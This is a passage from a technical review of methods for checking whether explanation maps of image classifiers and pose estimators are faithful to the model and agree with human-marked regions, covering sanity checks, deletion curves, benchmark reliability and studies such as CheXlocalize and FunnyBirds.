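XPose depends on the true joints even more than PoseIG does, since it needs them both to place the masks and to measure accuracy. Its main results are averages over a dataset, so they don't explain individual predictions. Because only keypoints can be players, the background can never receive credit, so XPose could not have found the black borders behind the knuckle shortcut or the markers around the toy ape.

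Qiu and colleagues used their findings to improve training by hiding one joint from each group and leaving its neighbours visible. For one well-known model, accuracy on COCO rose from 74.5 to 75.5, compared with 74.9 when they hid random patches.

### Attention maps from the model itself

TransPose (Yang, Quan and colleagues, 2020) is a pose estimator designed to produce its own explanation maps. These maps come from the model's architecture rather than a post-hoc method, so a model without the same layers cannot produce them.

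The network first extracts features with convolutions and then passes them through several attention layers. In each attention layer, every location in a grid collects information from all the others, with weights that add up to one. To explain a predicted ankle, Yang and colleagues take the weights that the ankle's predicted location assigns in the last attention layer and highlight every location whose weight is above a fixed threshold, without using the ankle's true location. They argue that these weights approximate a gradient, since a location's influence on the height of the heatmap at the ankle is roughly proportional to its weight and later layers treat all locations alike.

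In one photograph, a dog hides a person's left ankle. The area highlighted for that ankle includes its surroundings, the upper part of the same leg and joints on the other leg, which suggests that the model infers the hidden joint from the visible ones. Two versions of TransPose placed the same person's joints in exactly the same spots but relied on different areas, one mostly close to the joint and the other spread over the body. The design does not reduce accuracy. The best version scored 75.8 on COCO, compared with 75.1 for a strong conventional model with more than three times as many parameters.

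The evidence for the explanations is weaker than the evidence for the model. It consists of an approximate derivation and a few pictures, with no test of whether hiding the highlighted areas changes the prediction. By the last attention layer, each location also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a high weight on the right knee need not mean that the pixels there affected the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about attention in language models applies here too.

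PoseIG offers a partial independent check, because He and colleagues included TransPose among their body models. Their maps also show TransPose drawing on a wider area than the convolutional heatmap models do. In their example of a hidden left knee, TransPose used evidence from much of the visible body, but it placed the left knee on the right knee and did worse than the convolutional models.

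## Checking an explanation against the model before showing it to people

People cannot tell by looking at an explanation map whether it accurately describes the model. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) lists this among the drawbacks of human studies. If participants are shown maps that haven't been checked against the model and fail to predict its answers, researchers will struggle to tell whether the maps were confusing or wrong.

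Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a saliency map's appearance is weak evidence that it explains the model. They compared maps from common methods with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the model answered "bird" can easily mistake the outline for the reason.

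### Deletion and insertion curves

In the deletion test, the class scores after each removal form a deletion curve, which should fall early if the map is faithful. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, use a common summary of the curve, the average drop over $L$ steps:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

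Here $x^{(0)}$ is the untouched image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $f$ is the probability of the class the model predicted. An insertion curve instead starts from a fully blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels, most important first, so a faithful map should make the score rise early.

Pixels cannot simply vanish, so the researcher has to fill the gap with something, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose a classifier gives a tennis photograph a score of 0.90, and the photograph has three regions: a black racket, a pale ball and the court. Map A ranks them racket, ball, court. Map B ranks them ball, racket, court. These invented scores show what could happen with two fills:

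| Fill and map | Start | One region removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, map A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Black, map B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.450 |
| White, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| White, map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.363 |

Black paint barely changes a black racket, so map A, which ranks the racket first, seems to have started with an unimportant region, and map B scores better. White paint hides the racket but barely changes the pale ball, which map B ranks first, so map A scores better even though the model and both maps are the same.

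Tomsett and colleagues compared two fills for removed pixels, the dataset's average colour and random colours, on a small network trained on 32 × 32 pixel photographs. They note that earlier researchers had mostly chosen a fill without explaining why, and conclude that such details can significantly change the measured faithfulness.

A photograph full of patches is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, help separate the two causes. Their standard network recognised 87.1% of car photographs, but only 56.4% after they masked or blurred parts of them, as these tests do. When they added such altered photographs to the training data, accuracy on them rose to 69.5%, with no loss on ordinary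 ones. So about 13 of the 31 lost percentage points were probably due to unfamiliarity. The results for birds and aircraft were similar. On colonoscopy images, where the alterations lowered accuracy by only 11 points, the extra training did not help.

Blurring changes an image less than blacking out does, because coarse shapes and colours remain. But if the model relies on coarse colours, an insertion curve that begins with a blurred image starts at a high score and has little room to rise.

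Both curves depend only on the order of the pixels. Two maps that rank the pixels alike get the same score, even if one gives 90% of its credit to one pixel and the other spreads its credit almost evenly, and a participant would see two very different pictures. Gomez and Mouchère therefore also use versions that correlate the credit of each region with the change in the model's score when that region is masked or revealed.

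### Retraining after removal

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing a model on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the researcher computes a map for every training image, alters the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. If the maps marked the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

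But this test measures the new network, not the one that needs explaining. Suppose the original network recognises tennis scenes by the racket, and the maps correctly mark it. With the racket removed, the new network can learn to use the ball instead, so its accuracy stays high and the correct maps fail the test. The new network can also learn from the shape of the gap, since a racket-shaped hole is still a good sign of a racket. Govi and colleagues suspected that the pose networks they trained with black squares over the markers did something similar.

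ROAR also gives each method a single score over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether a particular map is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their experiments for that reason and because every step requires training a network from scratch.

### Randomising the model's weights

A faithful map should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back towards the image, and recomputed the maps after each stage. Inception v3, a widely used classifier of everyday photographs, took 17 stages. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

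Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods therefore depend little on what the network has learned.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their credit stayed similar, but the signs became random almost at once. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline a bright pixel can receive a large credit even if the gradients are noise. A participant who sees only the size of the credits could mistake the map of a randomised network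 for a real explanation.

The design of a convolutional network also makes edges stand out in a gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter positions are active. This pattern of activity, and so the gradient, is constant across an evenly coloured area but changes at an edge. Outlines therefore appear in the map even when the filter is random.

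The test can only rule methods out, since a method that returned fresh noise every time would pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, which by itself would make the maps differ. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM passes, but on structural similarity, one of their measures, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse.

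Randomisation works for any output, not only class scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer layer by layer, and He and colleagues did the same with a body-pose model.

### Images whose relevant parts are known

Researchers who build the images themselves know in advance what evidence separates the classes. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) made a dataset, an8Flower, from a computer model of a plant. One version has six classes that differ only in flower colour. Another has twelve classes that differ in whether the flower or the stem is coloured, and in which colour. Each class has 1,000 images, made from 40 views of the plant with five crops and five rotations of each. A mask marks the part that distinguishes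 the classes, and the score is the overlap between the mask and the brightest area of the explanation map, divided by their combined area.

The mask shows where the evidence is, but not how much of it the network uses. A network can classify every image correctly using the colour from a quarter of the flower, and a perfectly faithful map of that network would score only 0.25.

Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what their networks use. Their FunnyBirds dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can redraw any bird without its beak, for example, and the fall in the class score shows how much the network relied on the beak. A bird without a beak would normally be as unlike the training images as a photograph with a black patch. Hesse and colleagues therefore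 randomly removed parts from the birds in half of the training set, and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct answer.

They then compared the importance each map assigned to the five parts with the measured importance. The table shows their scores converted to ordinary rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Input × gradient is a simpler method related to Integrated Gradients.

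| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Input × gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A different method ranks first on each network, so a method that does well on one network may not do well on another. The differences on ResNet-50 are too small to matter much, because retraining a network or enlarging the test set changed some of these correlations by about 0.06.

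The methods did better at the easier task of finding which parts mattered at all. When Hesse and colleagues removed every part that Integrated Gradients had not marked as important, the network's prediction stayed the same for 86% to 94% of the birds. Study participants could therefore put some trust in which parts such a map marks, but much less in which of those parts is brightest.

ProtoPNet, the classifier with built-in explanations, did worse than chance at ranking parts. Of 1,000 image patches it matched to a prototype, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the prototype, and about a quarter touched no part at all. Hesse and colleagues warn against close comparisons between different types of explanation, but these figures support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that built-in explanations need checking too.

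The measured importance is itself an estimate, because removing one part at a time, like occlusion, can miss redundant evidence. Cartoon birds also lack much of the clutter of real photographs.

### How reliable the measures are

If a measure of faithfulness is any good, it should rank explanation methods in much the same way on one photograph as on the next. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a way to test this from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. They treat each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and calculate how well the judges agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

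$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Tomsett and colleagues found that measures can be unreliable for individual maps, and that those they tested did not all capture the same property.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied this approach to a test based on mosaics. Each mosaic has four photographs, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. The main score, called precision, is the share of a map's positive credit that falls on the two correct photographs. They compared eight methods on two networks:

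| Mosaics | Alpha, ResNet50 | Alpha, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars (200 mosaics) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog (200) | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes (10,000) | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The ranking of methods is fairly stable with the larger network when the classes are easy to tell apart. It is close to random for the two dog breeds. This is partly expected, because the breeds share most of their features, so an explanation that credits the "wrong" dog may still be faithful to the model.

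A measure can have a high alpha without being valid. Fresz and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, the share of the credit on the correct photographs that is positive, for the four methods that can assign negative credit. On the dogs, alpha was 0.25 for precision and 0.98 for sensitivity. Sensitivity probably ranked the methods so consistently because one of them, B-cos, assigns hardly any negative credit anywhere and so scores close to 1 on almost every mosaic, whether or not its explanations are faithful. Precision can also mislead, since a map that put all its credit on a single pixel of a correct photograph would get a perfect score.

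Fresz and colleagues also looked for photographs that are hard for every method. Across the cat and car mosaics, the scores of different methods were mostly unrelated, and no correlation reached 0.6. LIME may therefore do well on a mosaic where Grad-CAM fails.

Gomez and Mouchère calculated alpha for eight measures of the deletion and insertion type, using 12 explanation methods and five datasets of 100 to 200 test images each. Alpha varied widely between measures. For the car photographs, it was 0.07 when the measure darkened the areas that a map highlighted, and 0.61 when it darkened everything else. They then retrained the network on altered images to make such images familiar to it, with a training objective that discourages overconfidence. The two values changed to 0.36 and 0.50. Across all measures and datasets, this combination raised alpha by an average of only 0.07.

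In one comparison of four methods on bird photographs, RISE came first on about 60% of the images before the retraining and on more than 80% after it. Even after retraining, another method did better on almost one image in five. Participants in human studies see individual maps, not averages, so a researcher who picks the method with the best average score still has to check the maps that the study will use.

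### Why a model's reasons may not be people's reasons

Some researchers train networks to predict human judgements and use explanation maps to look for the cues behind those judgements. This only works if networks with similar accuracy point to similar cues. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) tests whether they do.

One study used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity (how real each picture looked). It added a few new layers to each of six networks already trained on other images, and trained only those layers to predict the average rating. It repeated this training ten times per network, with different random starting weights and different divisions of the pictures.

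The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50 to 0.63. Noise in the ratings limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.82. The networks Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 had nearly equal correlations of 0.62 and 0.63.

Grad-CAM maps agreed well across ten training runs of the same network, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, but much less between different networks. With a method that masks squares of three sizes, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except for the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, which reached 0.35. LIME gave similar results.

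The two VGG networks, whose maps agreed best under masking, had not learned what distinguishes authenticity from technical quality. People's ratings of the two were strongly correlated (0.84). After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could explain, the VGG predictions had almost no relation to what was left (0.01 and 0.03). The other four networks' predictions still had a weak relation to it (between 0.15 and 0.24).

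The networks may disagree because they use different evidence, in which case every map could be faithful and still reveal nothing certain about people, or because the explanation methods are unreliable. The study cannot fully separate these possibilities, because Re Depaolini and Hasson did not randomise the weights or run similar checks on their own maps, and LIME's linear models captured only about half of the variation in the networks' predictions. The good agreement within each network is also less impressive than it looks, since the ten versions shared all their original layers.

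A map from one successful network is weak evidence about why people judged a picture as they did. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73. Masking can produce a map for this combined model, but the map explains the model's predictions, and linking it to people's reasons would still take an experiment with people.

### A minimum set of checks

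No single test is enough, but together they can catch the worst failures. For a classifier, a reasonable minimum before a human study would be:

1. Randomise the weights in stages and compare the maps in the form that participants will see. Drop any method whose maps hardly change.
2. Draw deletion curves with at least two fills, and include a random order of pixels and an edge detector for comparison. A method should beat both with either fill.
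3. Report the model's accuracy on the altered images. If it collapses, repeat the test on a model trained with such images, and use that same model in the human study.
4. Try the method on images with a known cue, such as FunnyBirds or a shortcut planted on purpose.
5. Report how results vary between images, and run the deletion test on the very maps that participants will see.

The same checks apply to pose estimators, with several changes. The deletion test should measure how far the decoded joint or rotation moves from the model's original prediction. Error against the true pose is a poor substitute because removing important pixels can move a misplaced ankle prediction closer to the correct position. For heatmap models, the results should also include the height of the peak, since a model can lose nearly all its confidence in an elbow's position without changing the predicted position.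 Results should be separate for each joint, and a median is safer than a mean when a prediction can jump from one ankle to the other in a single deletion step.

The fill used to cover part of an image needs more care in pose estimation than in classification. Black borders revealed the position of knuckles in He and colleagues' hand images, so a black patch may add new evidence about position while it removes the old. Testing a blurred fill, and patches of the same size in random places, helps to detect this.

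Weight randomisation can mislead when the explanation target depends on the distance to the true joint, as in PoseIG. Random weights can move the prediction so far from the joint that the target is almost zero, and the map then changes for that reason alone. Using each network's own prediction as the reference point avoids this.

FunnyBirds and an8Flower are classification datasets. The nearest equivalent for poses is Bin Zaqy and Bent's set of two-part images, which covers directions and rotations but not body joints. For joints, a developer would have to plant a cue, such as a border on the training images that reveals one joint's position, and then check whether the maps highlight it.

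## Comparing explanations with the regions people mark or look at

Once an explanation map has passed checks against the model, researchers can test whether it highlights the evidence that people would choose. They collect a human reference for each image, convert the map into the same form and calculate how well the two agree. The score depends on the model, the explanation method and the human reference, so a low score alone does not show which of them caused the disagreement.

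### Choosing the human reference

The easiest reference to obtain is an outline or box that a dataset already contains. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training classifiers, has boxes around the objects in many of its images. A box shows where the object is but not which part of it people need to see, and its corners usually contain background.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten participants to use a stylus to mark areas in 100 ImageNet photographs. Participants drew around the area that mattered most for recognising the object, or the area without which they could not recognise it. Summing their drawings gives a map with higher values where more people agreed. The two criteria can conflict, because a cat's face may be its most important part even if most people would still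 recognise the cat without it.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes the two online games that clicks mainly come from. In Clicktionary, one player selects parts of a photograph, which appear on a blank canvas for a partner, who must recognise the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe works the same way, but the partner is a classifier. ClickMe covers 196,499 images, against 200 for Clicktionary, but Fel and colleagues consider its maps less reliable. A ClickMe player may also learn what helps the classifier rather than what would help a person. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), ClickMe players favour the front or face of an object, which an outline of the whole object does not single out.

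Researchers make a map of eye fixations by placing a small blob wherever a person's gaze rested and adding the blobs together. The map depends on what the person was doing. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI*, had 20 people look freely at 160 photographs and later type out why each object deserved its label. When explaining, they looked more at a few key features and less at things unrelated to the object. Fixations and clicks also measure different things. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found that Clicktionary maps were at best weakly related to maps of where people look.

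In medicine, even an expert's outline of a lesion may be too narrow a reference. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) suggests using several levels of reference, from the exact outline to indirect signs around the lesion.

### Measures of agreement

Most measures need a yes-or-no answer for each pixel, so researchers keep only the pixels whose value in the map exceeds a threshold. If $H$ is the set of pixels that people marked and $M$ the set that the map keeps, then

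$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|},\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the map and the region people marked, divided by the total area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the map's pixels that people also marked, and recall is the share of the pixels people marked that the map also includes.

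Suppose people mark 40 pixels, the map keeps 50, and 30 are in both. The two sets cover 60 pixels in total, so the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. Precision is 30/50, or 0.6, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75. Changing the threshold changes all three scores, although the map itself stays the same:

| Threshold | Pixels kept | Shared with people | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 18 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
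| Medium | 50 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Low | 100 | 38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The choice of threshold could therefore make this map look precise or thorough. Mohseni and Ragan compared LIME with their drawings and found a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58, but these figures depend partly on how many superpixels LIME was set to show.

The pointing game, which needs no threshold, checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the human region. The score is the share of images on which it does. Large regions are easy to hit, though, and so are regions in the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put their subject.

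Correlation also needs no threshold. Pearson's coefficient compares the two maps pixel by pixel and falls to −1 when they are opposites. Similarity, another common measure, scales each map to sum to one and then adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose people rate the importance of three regions in an image as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the values in the explanation map are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.7 out of a maximum of 1, but the correlation is −0.93 because the order of importance is reversed.

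### How the reference changes the score

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) collected three references from the same 25 people for the same 60 photographs. The participants first sorted the photographs into six categories by pressing keys while a camera recorded their gaze. They then sorted the photographs again while deliberately looking at the most relevant areas, and finally drew a polygon around the relevant area with a mouse. Müller and colleagues compared each reference with Grad-CAM maps of one classifier. They kept the top 5% of every map and measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

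| Human reference | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Two randomly placed regions that each cover 5% of an image would score about 0.05 on average, so the drawings of deserts and wheat fields agreed with Grad-CAM hardly better than chance. Yet the correlation between the full maps was 0.55 for these landscapes, the same as for lighthouses and windmills. The 5% threshold probably explains much of the difference. Together, the participants' drawings covered 61% of an average landscape, so the top 5% of their combined map is a fairly arbitrary part of it.

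Drawing agreed best with Grad-CAM on objects, but Müller and colleagues point out that choosing it as the best reference for that reason is circular when the aim is to test the agreement. Some of the disagreement came from the gaze data, because people looked at boats near a lighthouse, which are irrelevant to its category. The Grad-CAM maps were also at fault, as they tended to highlight the lower part of a lighthouse, while people looked at and drew the more distinctive top.

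### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

The CheXlocalize benchmark compares explanation maps with experts' outlines. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a pacemaker, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. They knew which findings were present and had to mark where. Three other radiologists did the same task independently and also marked the single most representative point of each finding. Their agreement with the first two measures how well a human expert does, which gives a standard for the maps.

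The benchmark's creators trained networks to detect the findings and applied seven explanation methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation. An automatic procedure chose the threshold for each finding. The main comparison left out X-rays on which either the map or the radiologists marked nothing, so that a missed diagnosis would not count against the explanation method.

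Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and its pointing game score was 29% lower. The largest gap in IoU was 76%, for lung lesions. The network was very good at identifying X-rays that contained pacemakers, tubes or other devices, yet the brightest point of the map landed on the device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' point.

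Maps did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution is a likely reason, since each cell of its map spans more than 140 pixels of an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. On one of them, consolidation (a filling of the lung's air spaces), its IoU was 128% higher. An IoU cannot exceed 1, so the radiologists' score was at most about 0.44, which means they disagreed about where consolidation begins and ends. In the pointing game, which ignores exact borders, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding.

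Agreement also rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings. Part of this correlation comes from the analysis itself, which blanked the map whenever the network gave a finding a low probability, forcing the IoU to zero. In the pointing game, where the analysis did not blank any maps, confidence was related to agreement for only four of the ten findings.

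### Separating the causes of disagreement

The creators of CheXlocalize acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the networks or the explanation methods caused the low scores. The possibilities for a single X-ray are:

| What the network uses | What the map highlights | Agreement with the outline | Is the map faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion | The lesion | High | Yes |
| The lesion | Something else | Low | No |
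| A misleading cue elsewhere | That cue | Low | Yes |
| A misleading cue elsewhere | The lesion | High | No |

In the last row, the map scores well because it doesn't show a fault in the network. The human reference can also be wrong, which the table doesn't cover.

Measuring how well people agree deals with part of this problem. Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players at random into two halves, averaged the maps of each half and correlated the results. They divided every network's score by the mean correlation over 1,000 such splits, which was 0.66, so a network with a raw correlation of 0.33 scores 50%. In the study by Müller and colleagues, people's drawings and ordinary gaze overlapped with a Dice score of 0.57 for objects but only 0.17 for landscapes. A low score for Grad-CAM on landscapes means little, since people don't pick out the same area in both tasks.

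Comparing explanation methods on the same model isolates the effect of the method. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer used Mohseni and Ragan's 100 photographs to compare Grad-CAM with XRAI, a gradient method that scores whole regions. They tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which are built from attention layers. The table gives the mean IoU.

| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
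|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

XRAI agrees with people better than Grad-CAM does on EfficientNet and worse on the other three networks. The networks also rank differently under the two methods, with Swin first under Grad-CAM and last under XRAI. Each row uses the same network and human reference, so the difference within a row must come from the explanation methods. But the scores don't show which map is more faithful to the network. If Swin relied on the background, XRAI's map could be the more faithful one despite its low score.

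To settle that, researchers need a model that they know relies on particular evidence. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network with colours that always matched the digit and another with random colours. On test images with matching colours, the networks were 99.6% and 98.1% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal a problem. When the colours were random, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1% and the second's did not change.

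The brightest pixel of a plain gradient map fell on the digit in 70% of images for the second network but in only 5% for the first, where it fell on the square in 94%. Because the fall in accuracy independently shows that the first network relied on the square, we know that its map was right and that the low agreement with the digit was the network's fault. An explanation method that had highlighted the digit would have scored better and been worse. (The first network must have used the digit to some extent, since 46% is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The pointing game misses this because it considers only one pixel.)

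The second network's 70% also needs explaining, because that network had no shortcut to use. Some of the other 30% may be noise in the gradients. But the black space beside a stroke is also evidence, since it distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and the reference included only the strokes.

### The case for agreement as a measure of the model

If an explanation method is reasonably faithful, measuring its agreement with people can reveal a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) combines IoU, precision and recall for each image with whether the model was right, and so sorts a large test set into eight groups that a person can inspect. Its examples use LIME maps and ImageNet's existing boxes, so nobody had to mark new images.

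| Agreement with the box | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Uses nearly the whole trailer truck | Calls a moped a motor scooter |
| High precision, low recall | Recognises a tractor from its tyre | Sees dogs' faces in a shopping cart and answers "whippet" |
| Low precision, high recall | Uses a streetcar and its tracks | Uses a truck and the field beside it, and answers "harvester" |
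| Low IoU | Recognises a snowmobile from a helmet | Answers "church" for a moped in front of one |

Boggust and colleagues then spent 30 minutes reviewing a model that classifies skin lesions as cancerous or benign with a dermatologist. They showed examples from each group and asked open questions, such as how the dermatologist felt about the model. Many images had low IoU because the map highlighted surrounding skin or artefacts that appeared only in the benign photographs. The dermatologist said they would discard the model. But when the map covered both the lesion and the skin around it, the dermatologist was interested rather than worried, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible border.

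This is one expert's reaction to maps that nobody had checked against the model. Boggust and colleagues treat the faithfulness of the explanation method as a separate issue, but an unfaithful map could have led the dermatologist to reject a sound model. In their other case study, a researcher examined text reviews where the explanation and the human annotation did not overlap, and found that some of the annotations were incomplete or wrong.

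Bang and colleagues average such scores over a whole dataset to get one number per model, which they call explanation alignment. They trained a network to recognise smiles using photographs in which black-haired people mostly smiled and blond people mostly did not. The network was 93.6% accurate on test images with a similar bias, but the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map never fell on the mouth, compared with 26% of the time for a network trained on balanced photographs.

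A further experiment shows that this result could easily mislead. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the network on the balanced photographs, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. Using more detailed outlines of the parts of the face than before, they found that the brightest point fell on the mouth in 84% of images for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which mostly relied on the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, the third copy looks just like the biased network. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but only a test such as changing people's hair colour can establish the bias.

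Bang and colleagues also scored 195 ImageNet classifiers against the dataset's boxes, again with no new participants. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they applied to the 150 models with convolutional layers, so scores from different explanation methods are not comparable. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but plain gradients produce blocky maps for transformers, so the lower scores may be weak evidence of what the models use. The choice of measure mattered less, since IoU and the pointing game ranked the models almost alike (a rank correlation of 0.90). Some inaccurate models agreed with the boxes more than some accurate ones did. Agreement on ImageNet also did not predict how well a model adapted to another set of images.

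Fel and colleagues found a clearer pattern in 84 networks, using plain gradients and ClickMe maps. Agreement with people peaked at 38% of the human level and then declined as networks became more accurate. The most accurate network, with 85.8% accuracy, reached only 22% of the human level. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that the trade-off remained after the maps were shrunk 16-fold, so fine-grained noise in the gradients does not explain it. Fel and colleagues then trained several networks with a penalty for differences between their gradient maps and the ClickMe maps. The networks became both more accurate and closer to people, which suggests that human references contain information a classifier can use. After such training, however, high agreement is no longer independent evidence that a network reasons as people do, because the training directly rewarded agreement.

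### The case against it as a measure of the explanation method

The same scores become a problem when researchers use them to rank explanation methods. *There is More to Attention* (2025) defends this practice, arguing that agreement with people should take precedence over other criteria because people read the maps. But people usually read a map to find out what the model did, since they already know where the object is. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, argues that faithfulness needs its own test.

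A method can also score well without examining the model. Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into a single picture, roughly a blob in the middle, and used it as the explanation for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that agreed with people better than this average did.

Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) illustrate the problem in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, where they compare Grad-CAM with two methods from their own group, FEM and MLFEM. FEM marks the unusually high values in each feature map of the last convolutional layer and adds up the marks, giving more weight to feature maps with a higher average. MLFEM combines FEM maps from 16 layers. The human reference came from SALICON, a dataset in which 60 people viewed each photograph for five seconds. They saw a sharp image only around the mouse pointer, which they could move freely.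 The reference therefore records mouse movements rather than gaze, and viewers did not have to classify the images.

Zhukov and colleagues concluded from 50 photographs and thousands of distorted copies that FEM was the best of the three on correlation, similarity and stability. But FEM never uses the class score, so for a photograph of a dog and a bicycle it would give the same map for "dog" as for "bicycle". People who look around freely also take in whatever stands out, so FEM may match them well only because it finds conspicuous things.

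Zhukov and colleagues also propose that stability could replace human references where none exist. They measure it by how much the map changes relative to the change in the image:

$$L = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is a distorted copy, and $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are their maps. For FEM on noisy images that the network still classified correctly, $L$ had a correlation of 0.73 with the Pearson score against the human reference. When the distortion was a change in brightness, the correlation was only 0.20, and for Grad-CAM it was −0.01. A larger $L$ means a less stable map, so a positive correlation has the awkward implication that less stable maps agree better with the human reference. One possible reason is that both numbers fall as the distortion grows, but that would not make one a substitute for the other.

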